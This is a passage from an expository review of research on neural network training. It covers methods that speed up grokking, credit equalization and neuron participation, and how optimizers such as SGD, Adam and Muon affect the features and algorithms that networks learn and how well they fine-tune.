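Averaging mostly cancels out rapid fluctuations and keeps the steady part. The researchers tested the method on multiplication modulo 97 with a two-layer transformer. Ordinary training took 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the held-out problems. With w = 100 and λ = 5, training took 2,940 steps, or 1,920 if the researchers switched the method on only after step 500, when the network had already memorized the training set. Combining the method with a small amount of weight decay cut the number of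 steps by a factor of about 50 compared with ordinary training. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so training time fell about twentyfold. Training on the average alone, without the current gradient, was unstable and failed to reach the target accuracy.

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2026) attributes the delay in generalization to learning at very different speeds in different directions. Suppose the inputs to a linear model have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step then removes 10% of the remaining error in the high-variance direction but only 0.01% in the low-variance direction, so halving the error takes 7 steps in the first and about 6,900 in the second. If the model can fit the training examples using only the high-variance direction but needs both directions for the test examples, it will fit the training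 data long before it generalizes.

The gradient for a layer is a matrix that can be split into independent directions of different sizes. Egalitarian gradient descent keeps the directions and makes their sizes equal. In experiments with addition and multiplication modulo 79, 97 and 127, networks trained this way generalized within a few epochs, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau.

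Muon also evens out the directions of an update matrix, though it works from a running average of gradients. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared it with AdamW on small tasks such as division modulo 97 and the parity of 10-bit numbers. Networks grokked at epoch 103 on average with Muon, compared with epoch 153 with AdamW.

Sager and colleagues got the opposite result on addition modulo 31. Their Muon networks generalized 7,450 to 7,800 epochs after fitting the training data, compared with 1,300 to 1,550 for Adam. They used the same learning rate, 0.001, for both optimizers, which may well explain the reversal, since a rate that suits Adam can be a poor choice for Muon. Whether Muon speeds up grokking therefore depends on the other training settings.

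The papers that introduced these accelerators provide little information about the resulting networks. Tveit and colleagues recorded when accuracy rose but did not examine the networks' internals. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob support their explanation with accuracy curves and the gradient's size along different directions, which do not identify the algorithm a network learned. Lee and colleagues compared weights and found that accelerated networks ended up about 16 times closer to their starting weights than ordinary networks did. They warn against assuming that the two kinds of training produce the same kind of network. But distance between weights is a poor guide to the algorithm, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes.

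### The same algorithm on more neurons

Sager and colleagues did examine their networks' internals. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 60% of the pairs. The standard recipe was Adam with weight decay, and the researchers then changed only how much credit each neuron in the first hidden layer receives.

Credit here is the learning signal for a neuron, and its size is the norm of the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights. Under the standard recipe, some neurons receive far more of it than others. Credit equalization moves each neuron's credit towards the average for the layer:

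g̃ⱼ = (gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖) · ((1 − β)‖gⱼ‖ + βḡ)

Here gⱼ is the gradient for neuron j, ḡ is the average size of the gradients in the layer, and β is the strength of the intervention. The fraction at the front preserves the direction of the gradient, and the rest sets its size. If a layer has two neurons with gradients of size 3 and 1, ḡ is 2. With β = 0.5 the sizes become 2.5 and 1.5, and with β = 1 both become 2.

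To measure how widely a network spreads its computation, the researchers took the norm aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n · Σ aⱼ²)

Here n is the number of neurons in the layer, and multiplying the ratio by n gives the effective number of neurons. In a layer of four neurons whose outgoing norms are all 1, the ratio is 16/16 = 1, so the effective number is 4. If the norms are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is 64/88, or about 0.73, and the effective number is about 2.9. If only one neuron has any outgoing weight, the ratio is 0.25 and the effective number is 1.

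Full equalization raised the participation ratio from 0.60 to 0.99, or from about 154 effective neurons to 254. About 84 of the 256 neurons had almost no outgoing weight under the standard recipe, and none did after full equalization. The training loss stayed within a few percent of its previous value, but test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976, so the two kinds of network did not behave in quite the same way.

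Measuring participation from outgoing weights alone could be misleading, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The researchers therefore also removed each neuron in turn and recorded how much the logit of the correct answer changed. By this measure participation rose from 0.42 to 0.80, which is still a large increase, though smaller than the one measured from outgoing weights.

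They conclude that the algorithm stayed the same. For both kinds of network, they fitted a sum of waves of the form cos w(a+b−c) to the logits for the training pairs, and the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. The correlations between the logits of networks trained with different learning rules were 0.43 to 0.47, about the same as the 0.45 between standard networks with different random starts.

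This supports a shared algorithm at the coarse level of detail that McCracken and colleagues use, but the networks may still differ in finer details. The waves explained only 57% of the variance in the standard networks' logits and 42% in the equalized networks' logits. The equalized networks also relied on more frequencies. With only their six strongest frequencies, they got 69% of the test pairs right, compared with 86% for the standard networks.

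Not every learning rule led to the Fourier method. With sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, the network fitted the training pairs and then stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The learning rule can therefore affect the algorithm by leaving a network stuck at memorizing. Sager and colleagues found that every network that did grok learned the same general method, whichever rule trained it.

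### Weight decay again

Equalization works through weight decay. Adam normalizes its steps by the size of the gradient, so multiplying all of a neuron's gradients by a constant hardly changes the steps. The standard recipe here adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before this normalization. When a neuron gets very little credit, Adam therefore still takes full-sized steps on its weights, but these steps mostly shrink the weights toward zero.

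Sager and colleagues tested this by changing the two terms separately. When they rescaled only each neuron's weight decay, participation reached 0.99, just as with equalization. When they equalized the gradients but also rescaled the weight decay by the same factor, participation was 0.57, close to the standard value. Participation therefore depends on the size of a neuron's credit relative to its weight decay.

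The computation narrows during the grokking delay. In the standard networks, participation was 0.997 just after they memorized the training pairs. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and it changed little afterwards. The regularizer that causes the general method to replace memorization also reduces the number of neurons that method uses.

This also limits how widely the finding applies. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the same small networks were already widely spread, with a participation of 0.91, and equalization raised it only to 0.96. In a transformer of the type that Nanda and colleagues studied, participation was 0.955 with or without equalization. But in a transformer with a much wider layer of 4,096 neurons, equalization raised participation from 0.61 to 0.99.

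Dropout also spreads the computation. Sager and colleagues measured a participation of 0.95 with a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.99 with a rate of 0.5. Nanda and colleagues had seen a related change in their dropout networks, which used five to nine main frequencies, whereas networks trained with weight decay used two to five. The dropout networks' embeddings were also much less concentrated on particular frequencies. They scored 0.19 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 means all frequencies are equally strong and values near 1 mean a few dominate, while the weight-decay networks scored 0.55 to 0.80. Nanda and colleagues think the dropout networks may not have trained for long enough, and that dropout itself requires redundancy.

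A network's encoding can still change after it has learned the task. Sager and colleagues let standard networks grok, then turned on full equalization and kept training. Participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 0.98. The reverse change was much slower, and networks that had learned with equalization were still becoming more concentrated 30,000 epochs after the researchers turned it off.

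### What the spare neurons are for

The two encodings withstand different kinds of neuron deletion. When the researchers repeatedly deleted the neuron whose removal lowered test accuracy most, the standard network's accuracy fell below 50% after about 23 deletions, and the equalized network's after about 61. When they instead deleted the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, as engineers do to shrink a network, the standard network stayed above 90% accuracy until it had lost 62% of its neurons, and the equalized network only until it had lost 20%.

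The standard networks also learned subtraction faster after addition, reaching 90% accuracy in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the equalized networks and 1,410 for networks starting from scratch. The nearly unused neurons account for much of this advantage. When the researchers removed them in a separate set of runs, learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. The advantage depends on how closely the tasks are related. Both kinds of network took at least 1,800 epochs to learn multiplication, compared with 1,200 for networks starting from scratch.

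Reverse-engineering a network by removing the parts it doesn't need would also reveal the difference. In networks with layers of 2,048 neurons, the standard and equalized versions had the same test accuracy, 0.998. The researchers removed the least useful neurons one by one until accuracy was about to drop below 95%. On average, 73 neurons remained in the standard networks and 171 in the equalized ones.

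### Does faster grokking come with a different encoding?

Credit equalization lengthened the average delay from 500 to 900 epochs on the task of combining permutations of five objects, so it is not a way to speed up grokking. Sager and colleagues also trained networks with several other learning rules, and their figures can be used to compare speed and encoding. The delay in the table is the number of epochs between fitting the training pairs and reaching 95% test accuracy.

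| Learning rule | Delay in epochs | Effective neurons out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| LARS | 500–650 | 157 |
| Deep feedback control | 520–610 | 235 |
| Lion | 650–700 | 137 |
| Adam | 1,300–1,550 | 152 |
| Nero | 4,450–7,000 | 252 |
| Muon | 7,450–7,800 | 134 |
| Shampoo | 12,200–13,100 | 142 |

There is no clear relationship between the two columns. LARS, which rescales the gradient of a whole layer at once, was more than twice as fast as Adam and used about as many neurons. Deep feedback control, which replaces the usual gradients with signals from a controller that steers the output towards the right answer, was as fast as LARS but spread the computation over most of the layer. Nero, which adjusts each neuron's gradient separately and used no weight decay in these runs, was slow and also spread the computation over most of the layer.

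Muon kept the computation concentrated. It evens out the directions of a whole matrix, which does not give each neuron an equal share. In a further experiment, the researchers equalized credit between groups of neurons but left the differences within each group alone. Participation stayed near 0.60 with groups of eight or more neurons, rose to 0.75 with pairs, and reached 0.99 only with single neurons.

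The speeds in the table are not a fair ranking of the optimizers, because most ran at Adam's learning rate, LARS's rate was fifty times higher, and each optimizer had only three random starts. The comparison is still useful for studying what changes inside the network, because it includes one faster optimizer that changed the encoding and two that did not.

### Networks that generalize without a delay

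*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, meaning that test accuracy rose soon after training accuracy. Both kinds had the same architecture, data and regularization, and differed only in the size of their random starting weights. Larger starting weights led to grokking.

In networks that added modulo 113, each neuron mostly responded to one frequency, whether the network had grokked or learned steadily. The researchers measured this with a ratio that equals 0.5 when a neuron's weights are equal parts sine and cosine at a single frequency, and is lower when they are spread over many frequencies. The ratio averaged 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones. The result was similar on a second task, in which networks classified grids of up and down spins from a model of magnetism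 as ordered or disordered. Both kinds of network relied on the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions.

The networks differed in how far the researchers could compress them. The researchers removed a growing fraction of each layer's weights, smallest first, and recorded the accuracy. They defined compressibility as 1/(1 − a), where a is the average accuracy over all fractions from 0 to 1. A network that kept perfect accuracy until it had lost 80% of its weights, and then failed completely, would score 5. Among the steadily trained networks, smaller starting weights gave higher compressibility but also a higher training loss. Among the grokked networks, the size of the starting weights made no significant difference.

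The paper's most striking result is a 25-fold compression, in which a steadily trained network lost 95% of its weights and accuracy dropped by 5%. This isn't a clean example of one algorithm in two encodings, because it required ten times as much weight decay as the main experiments, and the measure of how closely neurons match a single frequency fell by nearly a factor of ten. Manning-Coe and colleagues say the Fourier representation was breaking down by then. With 30% more weight decay, the networks stopped learning altogether.

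The milder effect also depends on the training setup. It disappeared when the researchers increased the batch size from 64 to 200, and it did not occur in the magnetism task. So a network that generalizes without a delay is sometimes, but not always, easier to compress than one that groks.

### Weight decay in a small language model

Sager and colleagues also tried their idea on a language model with about 30 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. This time they changed the regularizer by scaling each neuron's weight decay in proportion to the size of its gradient, instead of using the same decay for every neuron. They kept the average decay the same.

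With Adam and ordinary weight decay, 24% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers (the layers that follow attention) ended up nearly unused. The balanced version reduced this to 1.3% and slightly lowered the loss on held-out text, from 1.378 to 1.367. Randomly deleting neurons also harmed the model somewhat less. As on the small tasks, equalizing the gradients without changing their ratio to weight decay did not help, and it left 31% of the neurons nearly unused.

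AdamW did better than either version, with a loss of 1.330 and 0.9% of neurons nearly unused, so developers who already use it would probably gain little from balancing the decay. Still, the comparison shows that two common ways of applying weight decay can leave a language model with very different numbers of nearly unused neurons. The researchers did not check whether the models processed language by the same algorithm, and no one has a complete description of such an algorithm for comparison.

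### Which level changed

Of the interventions here, adding weight decay has the clearest effect on the algorithm, because it moves a network from memorizing to the Fourier method. Reducing the training set can reverse that change even with the same weight decay. In networks that have generalized, the documented changes are mostly in the encoding. Credit equalization and dropout spread the computation over more neurons, and the size of the starting weights can affect how many weights a network needs.

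Changes to the circuit are harder to attribute to the training recipe. Networks trained with equalization or dropout used more frequencies, but the choice of frequencies also varies from one random start to the next. Nanda and colleagues analysed five runs with the same recipe, and each network used a different set of three to five frequencies.

The methods that speed up grokking the most are the least understood. Muon is a partial exception, since Sager and colleagues found the familiar Fourier method in networks trained with Muon, although at settings where it was slower than Adam. For Grokfast, the known difference is in the final weights, which could differ even if the algorithm is the same. A direct test would be to train networks with and without Grokfast from the same starting weights and compare them using the frequency measurements of Nanda and colleagues.

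## Optimizers: faster training and the order in which features are learned

On modular addition, every optimizer that Sager and colleagues tried either led the network to the same general method or left it memorizing. On many other tasks, several features or rules fit the training data, and the optimizer can affect which one the network uses. Much of the recent evidence concerns Muon, which developers of large language models have adopted because it trains them faster.

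### Three update rules

Let W be one weight matrix of a network and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. SGD usually keeps a running total M of recent gradients, called momentum, and moves the weights along it:

M ← βM + G

W ← W − ηM

The constant β, often about 0.9, sets how quickly old gradients fade.

For each weight w, Adam keeps an average m of the gradient g and an average v of its square:

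m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the formulas leave out a small correction for the first few steps. Dividing by √v means that a weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 and one whose gradient stays at 5 both move by about η per step. Theorists often study a simplified Adam that keeps no averages and uses only the sign of each gradient.

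Muon evens out a whole matrix by way of the singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. This splits the matrix into components, each of which connects one direction among the layer's inputs to one direction among its outputs. The numbers in Σ, called singular values, are the strengths of these components. Muon leaves them out:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Every component of UVᵀ has a strength of 1. If M has components of strength 3 and 0.1, SGD moves the weights 30 times as far along the stronger one, while Muon moves them equally far along both. An exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Developers normally use Adam for the parameters that Muon does not handle, such as biases.

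Muon trains networks nearly twice as fast as Adam or SGD over a wide range of model sizes, according to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The developers of GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V4 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 used it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

### How the path decides between solutions

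Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 3 and 1 and target 10. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 fit this example perfectly, so the loss alone does not determine which of them the model learns.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove which solutions simplified versions of Adam and Muon reach in problems of this kind when the weights start at zero and the steps gradually shrink. Simplified Adam moves both weights by the same amount and ends at (2.5, 2.5), the solution with the smallest maximum weight. Muon without momentum moves the weights in proportion to the inputs and ends at (3, 1), the solution with the smallest spectral norm (the largest singular value, which for a single row of weights is its length). For a new example with inputs 1 and 3, the Adam solution gives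 10 and the Muon solution gives 6.

Researchers call this implicit bias, which means that a training procedure tends towards some solutions over others that fit equally well, although no term in the loss favours them. Two optimizers can share a bias on a given problem, and plain gradient descent would also end at (3, 1) here.

How much the starting weights matter depends on other training choices, including the optimizer. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small image classifier many times and varied the size of its random starting weights. With SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version got more than 99.5% of the training images right, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam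 or Muon at the same learning rate, test accuracy varied by about 4 percentage points.

The apparent difference between optimizers depends on the training recipe. SGD with a well-tuned recipe (momentum, weight decay, data augmentation and a higher learning rate) removed the variation altogether and reached 94.2%. Any comparison of "SGD" with "Muon" is therefore a comparison of two particular recipes.

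### One component at a time or all together

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied the drawbacks that come with Muon's speed, starting with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. With two layers U and V, the output for an input x is VUx. Such a network can only learn linear rules, but its training is simple enough to solve exactly.

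The correlations between the inputs and the targets form a matrix. Each of its components is something for the network to learn, with a singular value s that measures its strength. The network has learned a component when the matching singular value σ of the product VU has grown from nearly zero to s. Under gradient descent, σ follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

Growth is very slow at first because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor, and these are close to zero. The weights stay near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but not at a minimum. A component of strength s leaves this region in a time roughly proportional to 1/s, so stronger components leave sooner.

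The researchers analysed a simplified version of Muon called Spectral GD, which has no momentum and uses the exact decomposition. Its steps keep their full size near a saddle point, so every component grows as σ = t² until it reaches its own s. This takes time proportional to √s, so the weakest components finish first.

The table applies both formulas to a strong component with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1. For gradient descent, both components start at σ = 0.001. Time has different units for the two methods, so only the order within each method is meaningful.

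| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Simplified Muon, s = 4 | Simplified Muon, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

At time 2, gradient descent has learned the strong component completely and only 5% of the weak one, so for a while the network computes a simpler function with a single component. This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simpler or stronger features first. Simplified Muon never computes this single-component function.

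The formulas assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, tiny starting weights already aligned with the components, and a gradient computed from the whole dataset at every step. In this example, the two methods end with the same function. The order of learning can change the final result only if training stops early or if several solutions fit the data, so the researchers then studied tasks with more than one solution.

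### A digit and a pixel

In the first of these experiments, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image in a set of handwritten digits. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the training images by the digit, the pixel or both. The researchers trained small convolutional networks with either SGD or full Muon, after tuning the learning rate for each optimizer. They then tested the networks on images in which the pixel was in the position for a different digit.

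On these conflicting images, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after 100 epochs, ten times the original training length. A simple classifier trained on either network's last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly. Both networks had therefore learned both features, but differed in how much each feature influenced the answer.

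SGD did better than Muon at the original brightness, but when the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD's best accuracy on images without the pixel fell below Muon's. According to the theory, SGD learns the stronger feature first, while Muon learns the two together. The digit is the stronger feature at the original brightness, but a very bright pixel becomes stronger than the digit, so SGD's simplicity bias then favours the shortcut. Adam could also do worse than SGD at the original brightness.

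### Combinations missing from the training data

Another experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to output the same vector for a given number regardless of its source. Each source and destination had its own layer, but all shared one hidden layer. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination.

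Dragutinović and colleagues compared SGD with simplified Muon on this task. Both networks fitted the training combinations perfectly, but only the one trained with SGD also gave the correct outputs for the 35 combinations left out of training.

The hidden layer suggests a reason. After training with SGD, it had about four significant components, as many as there are numbers to represent, as expected if the network translates every source into one common code. After training with simplified Muon, it had many more, which the researchers interpret as separate memorized mappings. A common code grows faster under SGD because it receives gradients from all the training combinations at once. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by making all the components of an update equally strong.

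This experiment comes closest in this section to showing that an optimizer changes the algorithm, because a network with a common code computes an intermediate quantity that a network with separate mappings does not. The researchers inferred the difference from results on unseen combinations and from the number of components, but did not trace the computation step by step.

They again used full Muon to train a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, which learned to continue sequences that cycle through the numbers 1 to 8 in fixed steps. For example, a step of 3 starting from 5 gives 5, 8, 3, 6, 1. The researchers trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested a step of −2. The network trained with SGD predicted the step −2 sequences nearly as well as the step 2 sequences, while the network trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD network relied on one head more than the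 other, and the Muon network used both more evenly.

This result is fragile. With SGD, the network no longer generalized to the missing step when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization (which rescales activations), or added ordinary layers of neurons after the attention steps. Language models normally have all three. SGD also struggled when the researchers made the heads smaller. Most developers of language models choose between Adam and Muon, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer Adam, because Adam and AdamW failed even in the original set-up.

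A further experiment supports the idea that the order of learning matters. When the researchers trained the transformer with AdamW but let the heads start learning one after the other, the network did much better on the missing step. The outcome varied a lot with the learning rate, however. Introducing the training sequences in stages had not helped Muon.

### Where learning everything at once helps

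Some useful features are weak only because they are rare. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains Muon's advantage with a small memory that stores the capitals of France and Italy. In the simplest version, France has the code (1, 0), Italy has (0, 1), and each capital has the same code as its country. If France appears 100 times as often as Italy, its gradient is 100 times as large. SGD therefore learns France's capital much faster, while Muon takes equal steps on both facts.

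Simplified Adam does so too in this version, because each fact has its own weight. But suppose the codes are (1, 1) for France and (1, −1) for Italy, each scaled to length 1. The update that reduces the loss is now proportional to a matrix with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). Simplified Adam keeps only the signs, which are all positive, so all four weights grow by the same amount. These changes cancel out for Italy's code, so the network learns nothing about the rarer fact from this step. Muon still finds the two components and strengthens them equally.

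Wang and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. SGD, Adam and Muon all led to nearly perfect answers about the people who appeared most often. For those who appeared least often, Muon did substantially better than Adam, and SGD did poorly. The gap between Muon and Adam shrank when the researchers made the frequencies more even.

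In a separate test on ordinary web text, most of Muon's improvement over Adam came from using it for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content from one position to another. The validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.924 with Adam, 3.565 with Muon, and 3.586 with Muon used only for those parts. Using Muon only for the matrices that determine where attention goes gave 3.893. Earlier work had identified the feed-forward layers and the content-carrying matrices as the places where transformers store facts.

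Ruan and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier with SGD, Adam and Muon, and language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with Adam and Muon. The Muon models did better on corrupted images and text and adapted better to new tasks. Their activations also had a higher effective rank, which means the activations spread more evenly over many directions. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* also reports that Muon gave higher accuracy than Adam in networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, and that both the weights and the activations had a higher rank.

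High rank was associated with better features in these models but with memorization in the task with seven sources. A researcher therefore can't tell from rank alone whether a network has learned a useful variety of features or many separate answers to the same problem.

### Small batches can restore the order

Muon's success is puzzling if gradual learning is so useful. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) points to the noise in small batches as an explanation. Muon keeps the direction of a component and discards its size, so for a single component it keeps only the sign. When every batch contains the whole dataset, a component 0.4 below its target and one 0.1 below both get a step of +1.

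A small batch adds random noise to each gradient, which sometimes flips its sign. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average step is 0.31 for the gap of 0.4 and 0.08 for the gap of 0.1. The average step is nearly proportional to the gap, as in gradient descent, so strong components again grow faster than weak ones. Jacobs and Burkholz prove this for linear networks in which the noise is large and shrinks with the loss. The separation between components is mild with two layers and stronger in deeper networks.

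Their simulations of linear networks showed the predicted change from parallel to sequential learning. The evidence from larger models is less direct, because the researchers measured effective rank at the end of training rather than the order of learning. In an image transformer, the rank of a matrix that controls attention rose by about 42% from the smallest to the largest batches. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only about 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by about 0.3% when the learning rate rose with the batch size.

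Small batches do not always make Muon behave like SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64 images in the pixel experiment and 512 sequences for the transformer, and the two optimizers still gave different results.

### The winner depends on the data

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum on artificial tasks with known rules. In one task, the label depended on whether two hidden signs were equal. The data contained three such pairs, and only one pair was active in each example. The rarest pair was active in 10% of the examples. The network also received thousands of inputs unrelated to the label.

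Muon led SGD by 12 percentage points on the rarest pair, as expected from its advantage on rare facts. Zhang and Liu then froze the weights attached to the background noise at their random starting values, so the noise still entered the network but training could not adapt to it. All three optimizers did much better, and Muon's lead disappeared. The pair was as rare as before, so rarity alone does not explain the lead. Muon's equal treatment of strong and weak components may still contribute, but its benefit evidently depends on what else the network can fit.

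In another task, the majority of 17 weak signals determined the label. The input also contained one strong cue, which agreed with the label about 90% of the time in training but only half the time in the test. In a third task, the label was the product of several signs, so a network that ignored even one of them could do no better than guess. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Test | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
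|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest pair, all weights trainable | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Rarest pair, background weights frozen | 84.9 | 88.6 | 84.4 |
| Majority of 17 signals, misleading cue | 35.7 | 38.3 | 24.7 |
| Pairs of signs, misleading cue | 81.7 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| Product of ten signs | 84.8 | 78.1 | 75.0 |

Of the three optimizers, Muon produced networks that relied most on the misleading cue in the majority task and least in the pairs task. The two results are not directly comparable because the cue was less reliable in the pairs task, where it agreed with the label in about 65% of the training examples. Still, they are evidence against the idea that Muon always favours shortcuts. All three optimizers did well on products of up to eight signs and performed close to chance on products of 13 or more.

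The networks had only one hidden layer, and each figure is an average over three random starts. Zhang and Liu measured which rules the networks could apply and left the internal computations for later work.

### Equal errors, different forecasts

Many of these experiments show a large difference between optimizers on a special test. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for differences on ordinary test data in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained four types of network to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day. They tuned SGD, Adam and Muon separately for each type and compared the forecasts on 564,795 test observations.

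The average errors were very close, and in 59 of 66 comparisons between combinations of network and optimizer, the difference was not statistically significant. To see whether the forecasts differed anyway, the researchers trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches, changing only the optimizer and its tuned settings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two networks' forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimizer with different random starts. The exception was the transformer with Adam and Muon, where the distances were about the same.

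The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. This is possible because one forecast can be too high where another is too low by the same amount. The networks also relied on different parts of the past. In one recurrent network, training with Muon put more weight on the middle of the 100-day history, while training with Adam put more on recent days. When the researchers used the forecasts to choose stocks, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between strategies with similar risk-adjusted returns.

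These are moderate differences in the networks' input-output functions. They could come from different algorithms or from the same algorithm with different weights on past days. The experiment does show that random starting weights are not the main reason two networks with the same error disagree.

### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues conclude from differences like these that researchers should design and choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. They argue that the architecture determines which functions a network could represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those functions training can reach. An argument about what an architecture can do is incomplete if no practical training method would find the weights it requires.

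One of their examples deliberately slows training by multiplying each weight's update by |w|^β, where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay near zero, and developers can later delete them to get a smaller network. The method requires careful tuning, but an equivalent earlier technique had already produced networks that keep their accuracy after losing many weights.

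Their other main example is that networks forget less when trained with Shampoo. In a second test of this, a network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, even at lower learning rates, while with Shampoo it still recognized some of the earlier digits.

Pascanu and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a special optimizer may be unnecessary, because developers could often get the same effect by changing how they express the model's weights. Pascanu and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody can redesign a large pretrained model, whereas anyone who trains it further can choose a new optimizer. The second objection is that it may be wiser to let a network learn from data than to build biases into its training. Their answer is that every optimizer already biases what a network learns, so researchers might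 as well understand these biases and use them.

The examples are small, and the researchers compare them to thought experiments. Given the results of Dragutinović and colleagues and of Zhang and Liu, a developer who wants to choose an optimizer based on the solutions it finds also has to know which features in the data are strong, rare or misleading. Large collections of web text rarely come with that information.

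### Changing the optimizer for fine-tuning

The choice of optimizer also matters when developers fine-tune a model, that is, train a pretrained model further on a narrower task. Most openly available models were pretrained with Adam, so a developer who wants Muon's speed for fine-tuning usually has to switch optimizers.

Qu and colleagues pretrained two language models of 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text, once with each optimizer, and measured the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each model improved more with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The Adam model's perplexity fell to 0.710 of its value before fine-tuning with Adam and 0.719 with Muon, while the Muon model's fell to 0.716 with Muon and 0.739 with Adam.

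The disadvantage of fine-tuning with Muon varied by task for Llama 2-7B, a larger model pretrained with Adam. In mathematics, the model solved 61.7% of test problems after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% after fine-tuning with Muon. On commonsense questions, there was practically no difference.

The researchers' explanation is that the two optimizers leave differently structured weights, and that updates from the other optimizer disrupt what the model has learned. The best learning rate was lower after switching optimizers, which supports this explanation because it suggests that large updates did more damage. The researchers also tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. With LoRA, Llama 2-7B scored 59.6% in mathematics with either optimizer. This closed the gap, but Adam did worse than when it could change all the weights.

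*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds a less symmetrical pattern in models of 60 million parameters. For models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW always gave a better balance between learning new material and forgetting old material than fine-tuning with Muon. For models pretrained with Muon, the choice of fine-tuning optimizer made little difference. After 1.2 billion tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining, the Muon models had the better balance, but from 19.2 billion tokens onwards the AdamW models did. At these larger scales, the Muon models did worse even when fine-tuned with AdamW, so their greater forgetting came from the pretrained weights.

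## Data augmentation: reaching the answer sooner by another route

Unlike a change of optimizer, augmentation alters the training examples, so it can influence more directly which mechanism a network learns. It can make a cue less useful for predicting the label, or supply a step of the answer that the network would otherwise have to compute.

Randomly recolouring photos makes colour a less useful cue. Suppose a network has to tell tomatoes from cucumbers, and colour alone gives the right answer for 95% of the photos and shape alone for 90%. A developer then recolours half the photos red or green at random. Colour gives the right answer for only half of the recoloured photos, which lowers its accuracy over the whole collection to 72.5%. Shape is still 90% accurate, so it is now the better cue, although the labels have not changed.

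*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) proves a related effect in a simplified network, where two features identify each class. The network learns only one of them with ordinary training, but learns both with an augmentation that weakens such features.

### Colour, texture and shape

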